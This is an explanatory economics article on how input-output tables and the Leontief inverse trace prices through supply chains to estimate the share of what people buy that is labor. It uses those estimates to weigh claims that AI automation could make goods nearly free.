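# How much of what we buy is labor: tracing automation's effect on prices through supply chains

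## What does it mean to trace a price through a supply chain?

When someone buys a finished good, some of the money goes to the workers of the firm that sold it, some to the firm's owners, some to the government in taxes, and the rest to suppliers, who split their receipts in the same way. Tracing a price through a supply chain means following these payments from firm to firm until all the money has reached workers, owners or governments. Economists do this with input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other industry and what it pays for labor and capital.

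The method dates from the 1930s, and governments have long used it to forecast demand and plan production. It can now also help estimate how artificial intelligence might affect prices. If machines come to do most work at very low cost, the share of a price that pays for human work across the whole supply chain is a first guide to how far that price could fall.

### A loaf of bread

A shopper who buys a loaf of bread pays the supermarket. The supermarket has paid a bakery, the bakery has paid a mill, and the mill has paid a farmer for wheat. Farms received 4.8 cents of each dollar that Americans spent on bakery products in 2024, according to Arkansas Farm Bureau's *Farmers Receive Less Than 6 Cents of the Food Dollar*. The farm share is larger for flour, which takes fewer steps to make. The US Department of Agriculture's Economic Research Service estimates that a pound of flour cost 56.5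 cents in shops that year and contained 10.5 cents' worth of wheat. Bread also needs other ingredients, including the corn syrup and vegetable oil listed in the agency's *Price Spreads from Farm to Consumer*, and a bakery has to mix, bake and slice it.

Suppose a supermarket sells a loaf of bread for $4.00. It bought the loaf for $2.50 from a bakery that used 60 cents' worth of flour, and the mill bought 20 cents' worth of wheat to make that flour. The four sales add up to $7.30, more than the price of the loaf, because that price already includes the price of the flour, which includes the price of the wheat. Economists call goods and services that a producer buys and uses up in this way intermediate inputs. A firm's value added is its sales minus its intermediate inputs: $1.50 for the supermarket, $1.90 for the bakery, 40 cents for the mill, and 20 cents for the farm if the farm buys nothing.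 These must add up to $4.00 because every purchase that one firm subtracts is a sale that another firm counts.

Real farms buy many of their inputs. USDA Economic Research Service's *Food Dollar* (2026) puts farm sales at 11.8 cents per dollar of US spending on domestically produced food in 2024, and the farms' value added at 6.7 cents. The other 5.1 cents went to suppliers of things like seed, herbicide, transport and energy.

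Those suppliers have suppliers too. The refinery that makes the farm's diesel needs steel pipe, the steel mill needs electricity, and the trucks that serve them both burn diesel, so the chain loops back on itself and never ends. The total can still be calculated because firms at every step keep part of the money as value added and pass the rest to their suppliers. In the invented example, $2.50 remains after the supermarket, 60 cents after the bakery, and 20 cents after the mill. The remainder shrinks toward zero, and a matrix called the Leontief inverse adds up all the rounds at once.

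Firms pay part of their value added to workers and part to the government, and the owners keep the rest. Across a whole country, total value added plus imports equals final demand, meaning purchases by households, governments, investors and foreign buyers. So every dollar a household spends on bread ends up as somebody's income, at home or abroad.

### Who receives the grocery dollar

*A More Detailed Food Dollar* (Baker and Zachary, 2026) does this for the $904 billion that Americans spent on domestically produced groceries in 2023. The table gives the results in cents per dollar, with some of the smaller industry groups combined. A few sums are off by a tenth of a cent because of rounding.

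| Stage | Wages and benefits | Property income | Taxes less subsidies | Imported inputs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farms, forestry and fishing | 2.2 | 7.1 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 10.5 |
| Agribusiness (farm supplies) | 1.8 | 1.7 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 4.8 |
| Food processing | 13.3 | 9.1 | 0.9 | 3.4 | 26.6 |
| Transport and storage | 3.6 | 2.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 6.5 |
| Wholesale | 6.1 | 4.5 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 11.7 |
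| Retail | 15.6 | 7.8 | 4.5 | 0.6 | 28.5 |
| Energy | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 3.7 |
| Finance, legal, advertising, food services | 3.7 | 3.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 7.6 |
| **All stages** | **47.1** | **37.7** | **7.6** | **7.6** | **100** |

The last producer's wage bill is a poor guide to the labor in a product. In the retail row, shop labor accounts for 15.6 cents of the grocery dollar, a third of the total for labor. Food processors pay their workers nearly as much per grocery dollar as the shops do. The 15.6 cents slightly overstates the shops' own labor, because Baker and Zachary count subcontractors' work, such as making packaging for a deli counter, at the stage that hires them.

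An industry's direct labor share is the part of its own value added that it pays to its own workers. It is about 56 percent for the retail row and about 25 percent for crop growing, which the table includes in the first row. Like wages divided by sales, these numbers can mislead, because neither describes the groceries, which contain some of each industry's work. The total labor share does describe them. It is the part of the final price that workers receive at any stage, which is 47.1 cents on this accounting.

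That total is approximate. The 7.6 cents spent on imported inputs, such as Canadian wheat that an American mill grinds into flour, goes to both foreign workers and foreign owners, and the US tables do not show how it is split. The wage column also covers only employees. A farmer who works his own land draws no salary, so his earnings from that work are counted as property income, which is probably one reason labor's share looks so small on farms.

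Property income, which is everything that owners receive before tax, includes at least three kinds of income. One is the return on reproducible capital, meaning ovens, trucks, buildings, software and anything else that firms can produce more of. Another is rent, the income from owning something whose supply cannot easily grow, such as wheat land or a mineral deposit. The third is profit in the narrow sense, which a seller earns by keeping the price above what production costs. A seller's markup is the amount by which the price exceeds the cost of making one more unit. Cheap machine labor could increase the supply of ovens but not of river-bottom farmland, and it would not by itself force a seller with few competitors to charge less.

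The national accounts treat machinery differently from inputs such as fuel. When a farm burns diesel, the diesel is an intermediate input, and we trace its cost back to the refinery. When the farm buys a tractor that will last for years, the accounts treat the purchase as investment, which belongs to final demand, and the tracing stops. The price of wheat still has to cover the tractor, but that money appears as income to the farm's owner, who uses some of it to replace worn-out equipment. The 47.1 cents therefore excludes the wages of the people who built the tractor. The amount of labor in capital goods matters a good deal once those goods include robots.

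### Where the tables came from

Long before there was data to trace it, Adam Smith described how a price breaks down into incomes, in the chapter "Of the Component Parts of the Price of Commodities" (available on Econlib) of *The Wealth of Nations* (1776). He began with a nation of hunters in which no one had yet accumulated capital or claimed land. If killing a beaver takes twice as much labor as killing a deer, one beaver should trade for two deer, because the price depends only on labor. Once some people own capital and others own land, the price has to cover profit and rent as well as wages.

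Smith could not measure the parts. Wassily Leontief, a Russian-American economist, built the first input-output tables for the United States in the 1930s and advised the Bureau of Labor Statistics when it published the first official table in 1944, according to IMPLAN, which sells input-output software. The French economist François Quesnay had drawn a cruder table in the eighteenth century, but the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, in *The Prize in Economic Sciences in Memory of Alfred Nobel* (1973), called Leontief the technique's "sole and unchallenged creator".

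Early uses of the method dealt with quantities of goods. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) recounts that in 1945 Leontief projected how much steel the United States would need in 1950 and came within a couple of percentage points. Steel is a good test of the method because households buy almost none of it directly. The demand comes from the factories that make the cars and refrigerators households buy, and from those factories' suppliers. Military planners who feared a war with the Soviet Union then used the tables to study how fast American industry could return to making arms. The labor in a loaf of bread is calculated the same way, with dollars of wages in place of tons of steel.

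The most detailed US tables cover 402 industries. They rely on a business census that the government runs every five years, and they take so long to compile that the latest set describes 2017. Less detailed tables come out every year. All of these tables describe the production methods of a particular year. This limits their use for studying an economy full of robots, since a bakery designed around machines might use different amounts of almost everything.

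### The claim to be tested

RethinkX, a think tank that forecasts technological disruption, makes a sweeping version of the abundance argument in *Why will all products and services get cheaper, not just some?* (2026). The essay starts from the labor that the tables show at each stage of production. People extract the raw materials, process them, make the product, transport it, stock it and sell it. People also designed and built the machines, the power supply and the buildings. RethinkX argues that as the cost of all this labor falls toward zero, the prices of the products that depend on it fall too.

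Earlier automation didn't do this, according to RethinkX, because it reached mainly manufactured goods. Health care, education, childcare and construction still needed human labor, and many of them grew steadily more expensive. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease: costs in industries where productivity hardly rises climb relative to costs in industries where it rises fast. RethinkX expects AI and humanoid robots to remove that constraint. It also expects the savings to compound, because cheaper labor would make robots, energy and materials cheaper, which would make labor cheaper again.

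The essay also makes exceptions, more than its title suggests. The costs of prime land and rare materials contain no labor for automation to remove. Status goods, one-of-a-kind originals and things people value because a human made them would also stay expensive. RethinkX adds that regulation, taxes and concentrated market power can hold prices up even when costs fall.

The premise is sound, since every row of the grocery table includes wages. But the conclusion depends on labor's share of the price, which could be a tenth or nine tenths even if labor is present at every stage. If the 47.1 cents of wages in the grocery dollar vanished and nothing else changed, groceries would cost a little over half of what they cost now. That would be a large gain for households, but groceries would still be far from nearly free. Any further fall has to come from the other 53 cents, where RethinkX's compounding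 would lower prices and its exceptions would limit the fall.

The argument assumes that machines can do essentially all of the work. Such a system is usually called artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which here means AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost. Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, argues that this includes physical work, because a system capable of every remote job would also have the skills to operate a robot. If using AGI cost as much as a baker earns, the price of bread would stay roughly the same, but Binder expects the cost to fall to a fraction of that within a year of the first such system.

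A change in a cost can move a price only in proportion to the cost's share of that price. In an example from USDA's price-spread data, the milk in a $4.00 gallon is worth $2.00 at the farm. If the farm value rises by a quarter, the shop price rises by an eighth, provided that sellers pass on the whole increase. They may pass on less. The milk in a pound of Cheddar cheese cost 49 cents more in 2022 than in 2021, but the shop price rose by only 32 cents. Pass-through, the fraction of a change in cost that reaches the buyer, may also be incomplete when costs fall, in which case the seller keeps the difference.

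Every dollar of a price is somebody's income, so if automation lowers prices by eliminating wages, workers lose the income that shoppers save. For American groceries in 2023, those wages came to $426 billion. A household that lives on its pay could see the price of bread halve and still be worse off, while one that owns land or shares in a robot manufacturer might gain from both lower prices and higher income from those assets.

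Being needed also gives people leverage, beyond the money they earn. Workers can strike, and governments have depended on their citizens as taxpayers and soldiers. Binder credits this dependence with supporting political accountability. He points to rulers who live on oil revenue and can already ignore their people, and he warns that full automation could put every government in that position. Even if bread became cheap, it is unclear what leverage people would keep if nobody needed their labor.

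## How is the total labor in a price calculated?

Because supply chains loop, nobody can trace a price to the end one firm at a time. Leontief instead wrote one equation for each industry, setting its price equal to the cost of its intermediate inputs plus its value added, and solved all the equations together. Solving them for three industries takes a few lines of algebra, and a computer can solve them for the 402 industries in the detailed US tables almost instantly.

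### One equation for each industry

Imagine an economy with only three industries. Each column of the table shows where one dollar of an industry's revenue goes.

| | Energy | Food | Services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys energy | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Buys food | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Buys services | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Pays for labor | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| Pays for capital | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Pays rent | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
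| **Total** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **1.00** |

The energy industry pays a lot of rent because it needs oil and gas deposits, and the food industry buys food from itself because it includes both farms and bakeries. The economy has no taxes, no foreign trade, and no profit beyond an ordinary return on capital.

The price of a unit of food has to satisfy

p(food) = 0.10 p(energy) + 0.20 p(food) + 0.20 p(services) + 0.50

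where 0.50 is the food industry's value added. Energy and services have equations of the same kind. To write all three at once, let A be the grid formed by the first three rows of the table. Its entry in row i and column j is the amount of product i that industry j uses to make one unit of its own product. Let p be the column of prices, and let v be the column of value added per unit, which is 0.80 for energy, 0.50 for food and 0.80 for services. Then

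p = A′p + v

The prime mark means that the rows and columns of A have swapped places, which lines up each industry's purchases with the prices it pays. Subtracting A′p from both sides gives (I − A′)p = v, where I is the identity matrix, the matrix counterpart of the number 1. With ordinary numbers the next step would be to divide. With matrices it is to multiply by an inverse:

p = (I − A′)⁻¹v

So the prices depend only on the recipes in A and the incomes in v. The matrix (I − A′)⁻¹ is the Leontief inverse, (I − A)⁻¹, with its rows and columns swapped.

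In the invented economy, a unit is whatever one dollar buys at current prices, so all three prices equal 1. The equation is easier to see at work in bushels and yards. The encyclopedia entry *Input–Output Analysis*, from the 1960s, describes an economy that makes wheat and cloth, with wages as the only value added. Growing a bushel of wheat takes a quarter of a bushel of wheat, 0.14 yards of cloth and 80 cents of wages. Making a yard of cloth takes 0.40 bushels of wheat, 0.12 yards of cloth and $3.60 of wages. The only prices that cover both sets of costs are $2 a bushel and $5 a yard. At those prices, a bushel of wheat costs 50 cents in wheat, 70 cents in cloth and 80 cents in wages. The wheat growers' own payroll is 40 percent of the price, but the whole $2 goes to workers because wages are the only income in that economy.

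### Adding up the rounds of purchases

The Leontief inverse also has a more intuitive form. It equals an endless sum:

(I − A)⁻¹ = I + A + A² + A³ + …

Each term is one round of purchases. Suppose a household in the three-industry economy buys a dollar's worth of food. The food industry spends 10 cents of it on energy, 20 cents on food and 20 cents on services. Those suppliers then buy their own inputs, and their suppliers do the same. The table shows the sales in each of the first rounds and the wages those sales pay for.

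| Round | Energy sold | Food sold | Services sold | Wages paid | Wages so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The household's purchase | 0 | 1.000 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.190 | 0.440 |
| 2 | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.080 | 0.066 | 0.506 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.008 | 0.024 | 0.019 | 0.525 |
| 4 | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.530 |
| **All rounds** | **0.156** | **1.250** | **0.313** | **0.531** | |

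The 4 cents of energy in round 2 arrive by three paths. Energy suppliers buy 1 cent's worth from each other, food suppliers buy 2 cents' worth, and service firms buy 1 cent's worth. In *Interdependent Total Factor Productivity in an Input-Output model*, Bombarde and Krause (2023) describe each entry of the Leontief inverse as the sum of all such paths between two industries, weighted by the purchases along the way.

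The sales in the bottom row add up to $1.72 for one dollar of food because they involve the same double counting as the loaf of bread example. Long supply chains produce much larger totals. According to *Concepts and Methods of the U.S. Input-Output Accounts* (Horowitz and Planting, 2006), a $20,000 car required about $53,000 of output from all industries in 1997, including $16,000 from carmakers, $8,700 from makers of car parts, and $20 from livestock farms. The incomes that make up the car's price still add up to $20,000.

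The sum converges only if the rounds shrink. In a table measured in dollars, they shrink if every industry spends less on intermediate inputs than it earns from sales, because part of each dollar then becomes income in every round. The invented economy meets this condition, since energy and services each spend 20 cents of every dollar of sales on inputs and food spends 50.

This test can give the wrong answer for tables in physical units, because measuring wheat in pounds instead of bushels changes the sums. In 1949, David Hawkins and Herbert Simon published a condition that works in any units. It uses the determinants of the square blocks that start at the top left corner of I − A, from the single entry up to the full matrix. If all of these determinants are positive, every price and output is guaranteed to be non-negative. For the invented economy, the determinants are 0.90, 0.72 and 0.608.

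The condition rules out economies that use up more than they make. If producing a barrel of oil took 1.1 barrels of oil, the rounds would keep growing, from 1.1 barrels to 1.21 to 1.33 and so on. The algebra would still give an answer, since 1/(1 − 1.1) is −10, but output can't be negative. Real economies meet the condition, and according to the encyclopedia entry, small errors in A cause only small errors in the inverse for economies that do.

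### Replacing value added with labor

So far the price equation has only confirmed that each price equals all the incomes inside it. To find labor's part, split value added into payments for labor, capital and rent, so that v = l + k + r. Multiplying each piece by the inverse splits the price in the same way. The total labor shares, written here as λ, are therefore

λ = (I − A′)⁻¹l

where l holds the labor payments 0.20, 0.25 and 0.60. This is the price equation with wages in place of value added, and it says that the labor in a product is the producer's own labor plus the labor in its inputs. Written out, it becomes three equations:

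λ(energy) = 0.20 + 0.10 λ(energy) + 0.10 λ(services)

λ(food) = 0.25 + 0.10 λ(energy) + 0.20 λ(food) + 0.20 λ(services)

λ(services) = 0.60 + 0.05 λ(energy) + 0.15 λ(services)

Neither energy nor services buys any food, so their equations can be solved first. The energy equation gives λ(energy) = 0.222 + 0.111 λ(services). Substituting that into the services equation gives 0.844 λ(services) = 0.611, so λ(services) is 0.724 and λ(energy) is 0.303. In the food equation, purchased energy then contributes 0.030 of labor and purchased services contribute 0.145. Adding food's own labor of 0.25 gives 0.425, which equals 0.80 λ(food). So λ(food) is 0.531, the total that the rounds were approaching.

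Repeating the calculation with k and r gives the rest of each price.

| | Direct labor share | Total labor share | Capital, all stages | Rent, all stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 25% | 0.303 | 0.355 | 0.342 |
| Food | 50% | 0.531 | 0.281 | 0.188 |
| Services | 75% | 0.724 | 0.197 | 0.079 |

The total labor shares are closer together than the direct ones, because every product contains some of its suppliers' work. One dollar spent on food ends up as 62.5 cents of value added in the food industry, 25 cents in services and 12.5 cents in energy. If we weight their direct labor shares of 50, 75 and 25 percent by those amounts, we get 53.1 percent again. A total labor share is always a weighted average like this, so it can't fall outside the range of direct shares in the supply chain.

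For food, the two measures differ by only three percentage points, even though about 41 percent of the labor in food is done outside the food industry, mostly in services. The measures are close because food's suppliers happen to include one industry that uses a lot of labor and one that uses little.

The direct share also changes when a firm merely reorganizes. Suppose food producers dismiss their own cleaners and accountants, who cost 10 cents per dollar of sales, and buy 10 cents' worth of services instead. Food's direct labor share drops from 50 to 37.5 percent, but its total labor share drops only from 53.1 to 49.7 percent, because most of the new bill goes to the service firms' workers. Mertens (2019) found that outsourcing in the United States was an important reason for falling labor shares in many industries but had little effect on the aggregate labor share.

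The same method can trace other kinds of income through the supply chain. *A Value Chain Approach to Measuring the U.S. Production Structure* (Samuels and Senel, 2026) illustrates why this is useful with the example of farms, which have no research and development (R&D) capital of their own in the US accounts but buy a lot from chemical companies that do. The paper therefore applies the method to two kinds of labor, workers with and without a bachelor's degree, and five kinds of capital, including R&D, software and information technology.

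### Building the matrix from business records

Statisticians calculate the bakery column of A from two tables, since no survey collects it directly. They fill in these tables from censuses, surveys and company accounts. A use table records which products each industry buys and what it pays in wages, taxes and income to owners. A supply table, usually called a make table in the US, records which industries make each product. Horowitz and Planting compare the use table to a set of recipes, in which the bakery column lists the dollars spent on flour, eggs, yeast and everything else that went into a year's baked goods.

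Both tables are necessary because industries and products don't match one to one. Bakeries also make flour mixes and frozen food, and some of a country's ice cream comes from milk plants. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the American tables, sets out the algebra in BEA's *Mathematical Derivation of the Total Requirements Tables for Input-Output Analysis* (2017). Dividing each column of the use table by the industry's total output gives a matrix B, the inputs per dollar of output. Dividing each column of the make table by the total output of the product gives a matrix D, each industry's share in making that product. Multiplying them gives BD, which shows the products needed to make each product and takes the place of A. If l is now the labor cost per dollar of each industry's output, the total labor shares of the products are

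λ′ = l′D(I − BD)⁻¹

We also need to estimate what goes into the milk plant's ice cream. We could assume that the plant uses the same mix of inputs for ice cream as for milk, or the same mix as a dedicated ice cream factory. The second assumption sounds more realistic, but it can require more of an ingredient than the milk industry bought in total. BEA combines the two assumptions. When a side product needs very different inputs from an industry's main product, BEA moves that product's output and estimated inputs to the industry that specializes in it. For the remaining side products, BEA assumes the industry's average mix of inputs.

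Horowitz and Planting also explain that much of the table is estimated. For the 1997 tables, analysts looked for purchases that an industry must have made but that were missing from the data, often by checking the previous set of tables. They added estimates, and a program scaled these until the uses of each product matched its supply. Then they adjusted each industry's operating surplus, the row for income to owners, until its total costs equaled its output, while keeping employee pay at the level already agreed on. Errors in the purchases therefore affected owners' income but not the industry's own wage bill, which is somewhat reassuring if the tables are used mainly to measure labor.

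The owners' row is also cruder in real data than in the invented economy. A US use table does not separate rent from the return on capital. Samuels and Senel get their detail from another set of accounts, built on the assumption that firms earn no pure profit, so income from a markup counts as a return on capital. The owners' row also includes the wages of the people who built the machines, as with the farm's tractor.

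The last step is to match the tables to shop prices. Input-output tables usually value a good at the price the manufacturer receives and treat transport and selling as separate services. American households spent $3,194 million on vacuum cleaners in 1997, according to Horowitz and Planting. Manufacturers received $1,996 million of it, retailers $850 million (including sales taxes), wholesalers $278 million, and trucking and rail companies $71 million. The labor share of a vacuum cleaner's shop price is therefore an average of the labor shares in these industries, weighted about 62 percent to manufacturing, 27 percent to retail, 9 percent to wholesale and 2 percent to transport.

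### Imports

The simplest way to divide up the money spent on imported inputs is to assume that foreign producers use the same mix of inputs as domestic ones. This assumption is implicit in BEA's total requirements tables, which treat imported steel as if an American mill had made it.

To measure only domestic labor, statisticians remove imports before calculating the inverse. BEA's *Mathematical Derivation of the Domestic Requirements Tables for Input-Output Analysis* (2017) subtracts a matrix of imported inputs from the use table and repeats the algebra with what remains. The imported part of each price then appears as a separate item, like the 7.6 cents in the grocery dollar.

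In the invented economy, suppose half the services food producers buy come from abroad. Food's domestic labor share falls from 0.531 to 0.441, and 12.5 cents of each food dollar go to foreign suppliers. If those suppliers use the same recipe as domestic ones, their workers get about 9 cents, and the total labor share is still 0.531. If we assume nothing about them, the total labor share could be anywhere from 0.441 to 0.566.

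The matrix of imported inputs is partly guesswork because BEA has no data on which industries use which imports. It assumes that every buyer of a product imports the same proportion of it. If 30 percent of the steel used in the country is imported, BEA assumes that carmakers and bridge builders each import 30 percent of their steel, even if the bridge builders buy only American steel.

Trade affects labor shares much more in some countries than in others. *Inflation in Disaggregated Small Open Economies* (2024) adjusts labor shares for exports, including work that reaches foreign buyers through other industries. The adjustment lowers the average share from about 57 percent to 39 percent in small open economies, but only from 53 to 50 percent in the other economies. A wage increase in a small open economy therefore raises prices by about a third less than it would in a similar closed economy.

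Tables that link many countries can trace spending across borders. They can also detect American parts in imported products, which a US table counts as entirely foreign. But countries classify industries differently, and one country's reported exports often don't match its partner's reported imports. BEA's *Methodology for Preparing National Trade in Value Added (TiVA) Statistics* explains that the agency's single-country tables are more detailed and more up to date. For a country like the United States, where most of what people buy is made at home, giving up the cross-border links for these advantages is often worthwhile.

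### What the method assumes

The method assumes that recipes are fixed. If demand for bread rises by 50 percent, bakeries use 50 percent more flour, electricity and labor, with no savings from working at a larger scale and no switching to cheaper inputs. This assumption matters much more for predictions than for dividing up last year's prices, because the tables already record what industries bought last year. A bakery that could hire machine labor for almost nothing would change its recipe, so any forecast that keeps A fixed is at best a starting point.

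The calculation also assumes that each industry has a single average technology. If a factory that makes sliced bread and a shop that shapes sourdough by hand belong to the same industry, both loaves get the same labor share. More detailed tables reduce the problem, though Horowitz and Planting note that BEA grouped industries for the 1997 tables by their classification codes, with little analysis of whether their inputs were similar. Firms can differ a lot even in a narrowly defined industry. Yamano and Webb's *Accounting for within-industry firm heterogeneity in an Inter-Country Input-Output system* points to exporting and importing as activities in which they differ especially. The OECD's *What are extended supply and use tables and why are they useful?* describes one remedy, which is to split industries into groups of more similar firms.

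Finally, the calculation treats every dollar spent on a product as buying the same thing, which is true only if all buyers pay the same price. Electricity is an exception, since a large factory often pays less per kilowatt-hour than a small office. Suppose the factory pays 5 cents and the office pays 10, and each kilowatt-hour takes 2 cents of labor to supply. Labor is then 40 percent of what the factory pays and 20 percent of what the office pays. The table would use one average for both, which understates the labor in the factory's products and overstates the labor in the office's.

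## How much of what people buy is labor today?

American workers received about 48 cents of every dollar that US households spent between 1997 and 2023. Another 11 cents went abroad. Foreign workers probably received about 6 of those, which would bring the total labor share of household spending to around 54 percent. The share ranges from about 15 percent for housing to over 80 percent for legal services. It also differs between rich and poor households because they buy different things.

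### Where a dollar of spending goes

The 48-cent figure is an estimate by Samuels and Senel of BEA. The table shows their results for four kinds of final demand, in cents per dollar, averaged over the 27 years. It combines their five kinds of capital, and some columns total a tenth of a cent more or less than 100 because of rounding.

| | Consumer spending | Investment | Government | Exports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
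| Workers with a bachelor's degree | 24.5 | 25.0 | 32.9 | 25.1 |
| Workers without one | 23.5 | 27.7 | 22.8 | 23.4 |
| **All US labor** | **48.0** | **52.7** | **55.7** | **48.5** |
| Capital | 41.2 | 29.1 | 36.3 | 38.5 |
| Imported inputs | 5.6 | 7.7 | 6.7 | 13.1 |
| Finished imports | 5.3 | 10.4 | 1.3 | 0 |
| Labor's share of the domestic part | 54% | 64% | 61% | 56% |

The capital row covers much more than machines. In consumer spending, information technology, software, R&D and entertainment originals such as films account for only 6.9 of the 41.2 cents. The other 34.3 cents go to other capital, including land, buildings, vehicles and inventories. Samuels and Senel also count taxes as payments to capital.

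Government spending contains the most labor, partly because of how statisticians measure it. Nobody sells the services of an army at a market price, so the accounts value government output mostly by what the government pays its workers, as Giannoni and Mertens point out in *Outsourcing, Markups and the Labor Share* (2019). Investment would contain the most labor if we counted only the domestic part, where workers get almost two thirds of the money. Much of domestic investment is construction, which uses a lot of labor.

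The averages do not show a large shift from workers without a degree to graduates. The share of consumer spending that went to workers without a degree fell steadily, with annual values between 19.8 and 29.0 percent. Their share of exports fell more, with values between 17.9 and 31.1 percent. Graduates' share of consumer spending rose, with values between 22.1 and 28.8 percent. If the extremes lie at opposite ends of the period, as these trends suggest, the combined share of all workers in consumer spending fell only from about 51 to about 49 percent.

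Samuels and Senel don't try to explain the shift. New technology, changes in pay, or more spending on things like education could have caused it. Some of it probably just reflects the growing number of workers with degrees.

### The labor in imports

About half of the 10.9 cents that leave the country pays for finished goods, such as phones, and the rest pays for inputs that American firms use, such as the steel in a car. The total labor share of consumer spending could be from 48.0 to 58.9 percent, depending on how much of this money foreign workers receive.

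We can narrow this range by estimating what it would take to make the imports at home. Samuels and Senel applied American production methods to everything the country imports and found that a dollar's worth would contain 45.7 cents of US labor, 37.7 cents of capital and 16.5 cents of imported inputs. Labor is 55 percent of the domestic part. If foreign producers split their income between labor and capital in the same proportion, the 10.9 cents contain 6.0 cents of labor, and the total labor share is 54 percent.

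Foreign producers don't use American methods, so a worldwide estimate is useful. *Slicing Up Global Value Chains* (Timmer, Erumban and colleagues, 2014) used tables that link many countries to trace all the labor and capital behind manufactured goods, wherever the work took place. *Factor Incomes in Global Value Chains* (Chen, Los and Timmer, 2021) added the transport and shops that bring the goods to buyers, which earlier studies of this kind had left out. For a phone assembled in China, the calculation starts with the shop and the assembly plant and works back through the battery and the processors to the mines.

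Across all manufactured goods sold in the world in 2014, workers received 51.2 percent of the price before sales taxes. Using this number for US imports instead of 55 percent lowers the total labor share of American consumer spending only from 54.0 to 53.6 percent, because imports are a small part of that spending.

Workers' share of the value of manufactured goods had been 56.4 percent in 2000, and most of the fall came before 2007. Chen and colleagues suggest that companies cut their wage bills in those years by moving work to countries with lower wages, while the owners of brands and designs kept the savings. They also cite the 2014 study's odd finding that labor's share was falling even in the stages of production located in poorer countries, although those countries were taking over the labor-intensive work.

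As in the United States, the losses fell on workers with less education. Timmer and colleagues found a strong shift from less-skilled labor to capital and high-skilled labor. In *Are Your Labor Shares Set in Beijing?*, Reshef and Santoni (2019) studied whole economies, including services, and found that skilled workers' share of income rose throughout 1995–2014. Less-skilled workers' share therefore fell by more than labor's total share. Reshef and Santoni attribute much of the overall decline to China's entry into global supply chains. The industries that sold inputs to China used relatively little labor, so their growth benefited owners more than workers.

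These shares all measure pay, not hours worked. A shirt from a low-wage country may take many hours to sew but contain little in wages. Automating the sewing could save no more than those wages, however many hours of work it replaced.

### Differences between products

Giannoni and Mertens calculated direct and total labor shares for 66 private US industries, and the table shows a selection for 2016. Giannoni and Mertens assume that imported inputs contain as much labor as American ones, so the totals are comparable to the 54 percent for consumer spending, not the 48 percent. The goods are valued at the producer's price, before shops add their margin.

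| | Direct labor share | Total labor share |
|---|---|---|
| Housing | 10.6% | 15.3% |
| Gasoline and other petroleum products | 16.6% | 31.8% |
| Electricity, gas and water | 30.5% | 35.8% |
| Chemicals, including medicines | 28.6% | 41.8% |
| Broadcasting and telecommunications | 32.7% | 44.2% |
| Food, drink and tobacco products | 44.7% | 52.4% |
| Computers and electronics | 52.5% | 54.9% |
| Cars and car parts | 74.4% | 66.9% |
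| Restaurants and bars | 75.9% | 69.2% |
| Doctors, dentists and other outpatient care | 82.5% | 75.8% |
| Legal services | 89.1% | 83.3% |

The total labor shares still differ a lot, and housing has by far the lowest. Little of a tenant's rent goes to people who work for the landlord or maintain the building. The accounts treat homeowners as if they paid rent to themselves, and nearly all of that rent counts as income from property. Builders' wages don't appear here because a new house counts as investment.

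Housing was also a large item, at 10.7 percent of US final demand in 2016. Labor received 59.6 percent of all income in the country that year. Excluding housing, labor's share would have been about 65 percent.

Several estimates of labor's share of food roughly agree. Chen and colleagues estimate labor's share of food products worldwide, including retail, at 52.6 percent in 2014, almost the same as the American factory-gate figure. The grocery dollar described earlier contained 47.1 cents of wages, which is about 56 percent of what remained after 15.2 cents went to taxes and imported inputs.

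Labor's share of electronics is 50.0 percent in the worldwide estimates and 54.9 percent in the American ones. For most manufactured goods, the worldwide share ranges from 48.8 percent for medicines to 55.2 percent for metal products. Petroleum products are the main exception, at 37.9 percent.

Health care's labor share is harder to estimate. Giannoni and Mertens put the total share at 75.8 percent for outpatient care but only 53.2 percent for hospitals, whose direct share is 39.5 percent. Hospitals employ so many nurses that it would be strange if they paid workers such a small part of their value added. The estimates for education look equally odd, with a direct share of 38.3 percent and a total share of 45.4 percent.

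Samuels and Senel's results for 2023 suggest the opposite for education. In their data, the share that goes to workers with degrees drops by about 15 percentage points when suppliers are included, so schools and colleges must themselves spend a great deal on educated staff. The results probably differ because Giannoni and Mertens took their wage data from statistics on private business, which exclude nonprofits, while their value added data include them. Many American hospitals and universities are nonprofits, so if this explanation is right, the true labor share of hospital care is well above 53 percent.

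The 2023 comparison also shows that the last producer is an especially poor guide to the kind of labor in some products. The largest gap is in securities and investment firms, where graduates' share is about 20 percentage points lower for the whole supply chain than for the firms alone. Oil and gas companies and commercial real estate firms, by contrast, spend a smaller share of their value added on graduates than their suppliers do. Restaurants, trucking companies, bus and taxi services, furniture makers and textile mills all pay a larger share to workers without degrees than their suppliers do.

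Investment funds are the most extreme case in Giannoni and Mertens's data. Their direct labor share is 3.3 percent, because a fund is little more than a legal arrangement for holding assets. But funds buy the services of managers, brokers and lawyers, so their total labor share is 57.6 percent.

### When firms outsource work

Between 1997 and 2016, the direct labor share fell by at least five percentage points in about half of all private US industries. Giannoni and Mertens attribute much of this decline to outsourcing rather than automation.

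Much of the outsourced work went to professional and business services, a sector that includes accountants, consultants, cleaning companies and temp agencies. The sector pays about 90 percent of its value added to its workers. Industries' spending on its services rose from 7.6 percent of total output in 1997 to 9.6 percent in 2016. Its share of the country's cleaning and grounds workers rose from 36 percent in 2002 to 44 percent in 2017, and its share of computer and mathematical jobs rose from 40 to 47 percent. The sector's share of total employment grew almost entirely because jobs like these moved into it, not because the country needed more cleaners or programmers.

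To separate outsourcing from automation and rising markups, Giannoni and Mertens compared the labor each industry paid for directly with the labor in the inputs it bought, both as a share of sales. Their model implies that automation and higher markups should lower both shares, while outsourcing should lower the first and raise the second. In the data, the two shares mostly moved in opposite directions, even without imported inputs, so the work had mostly gone to other American firms.

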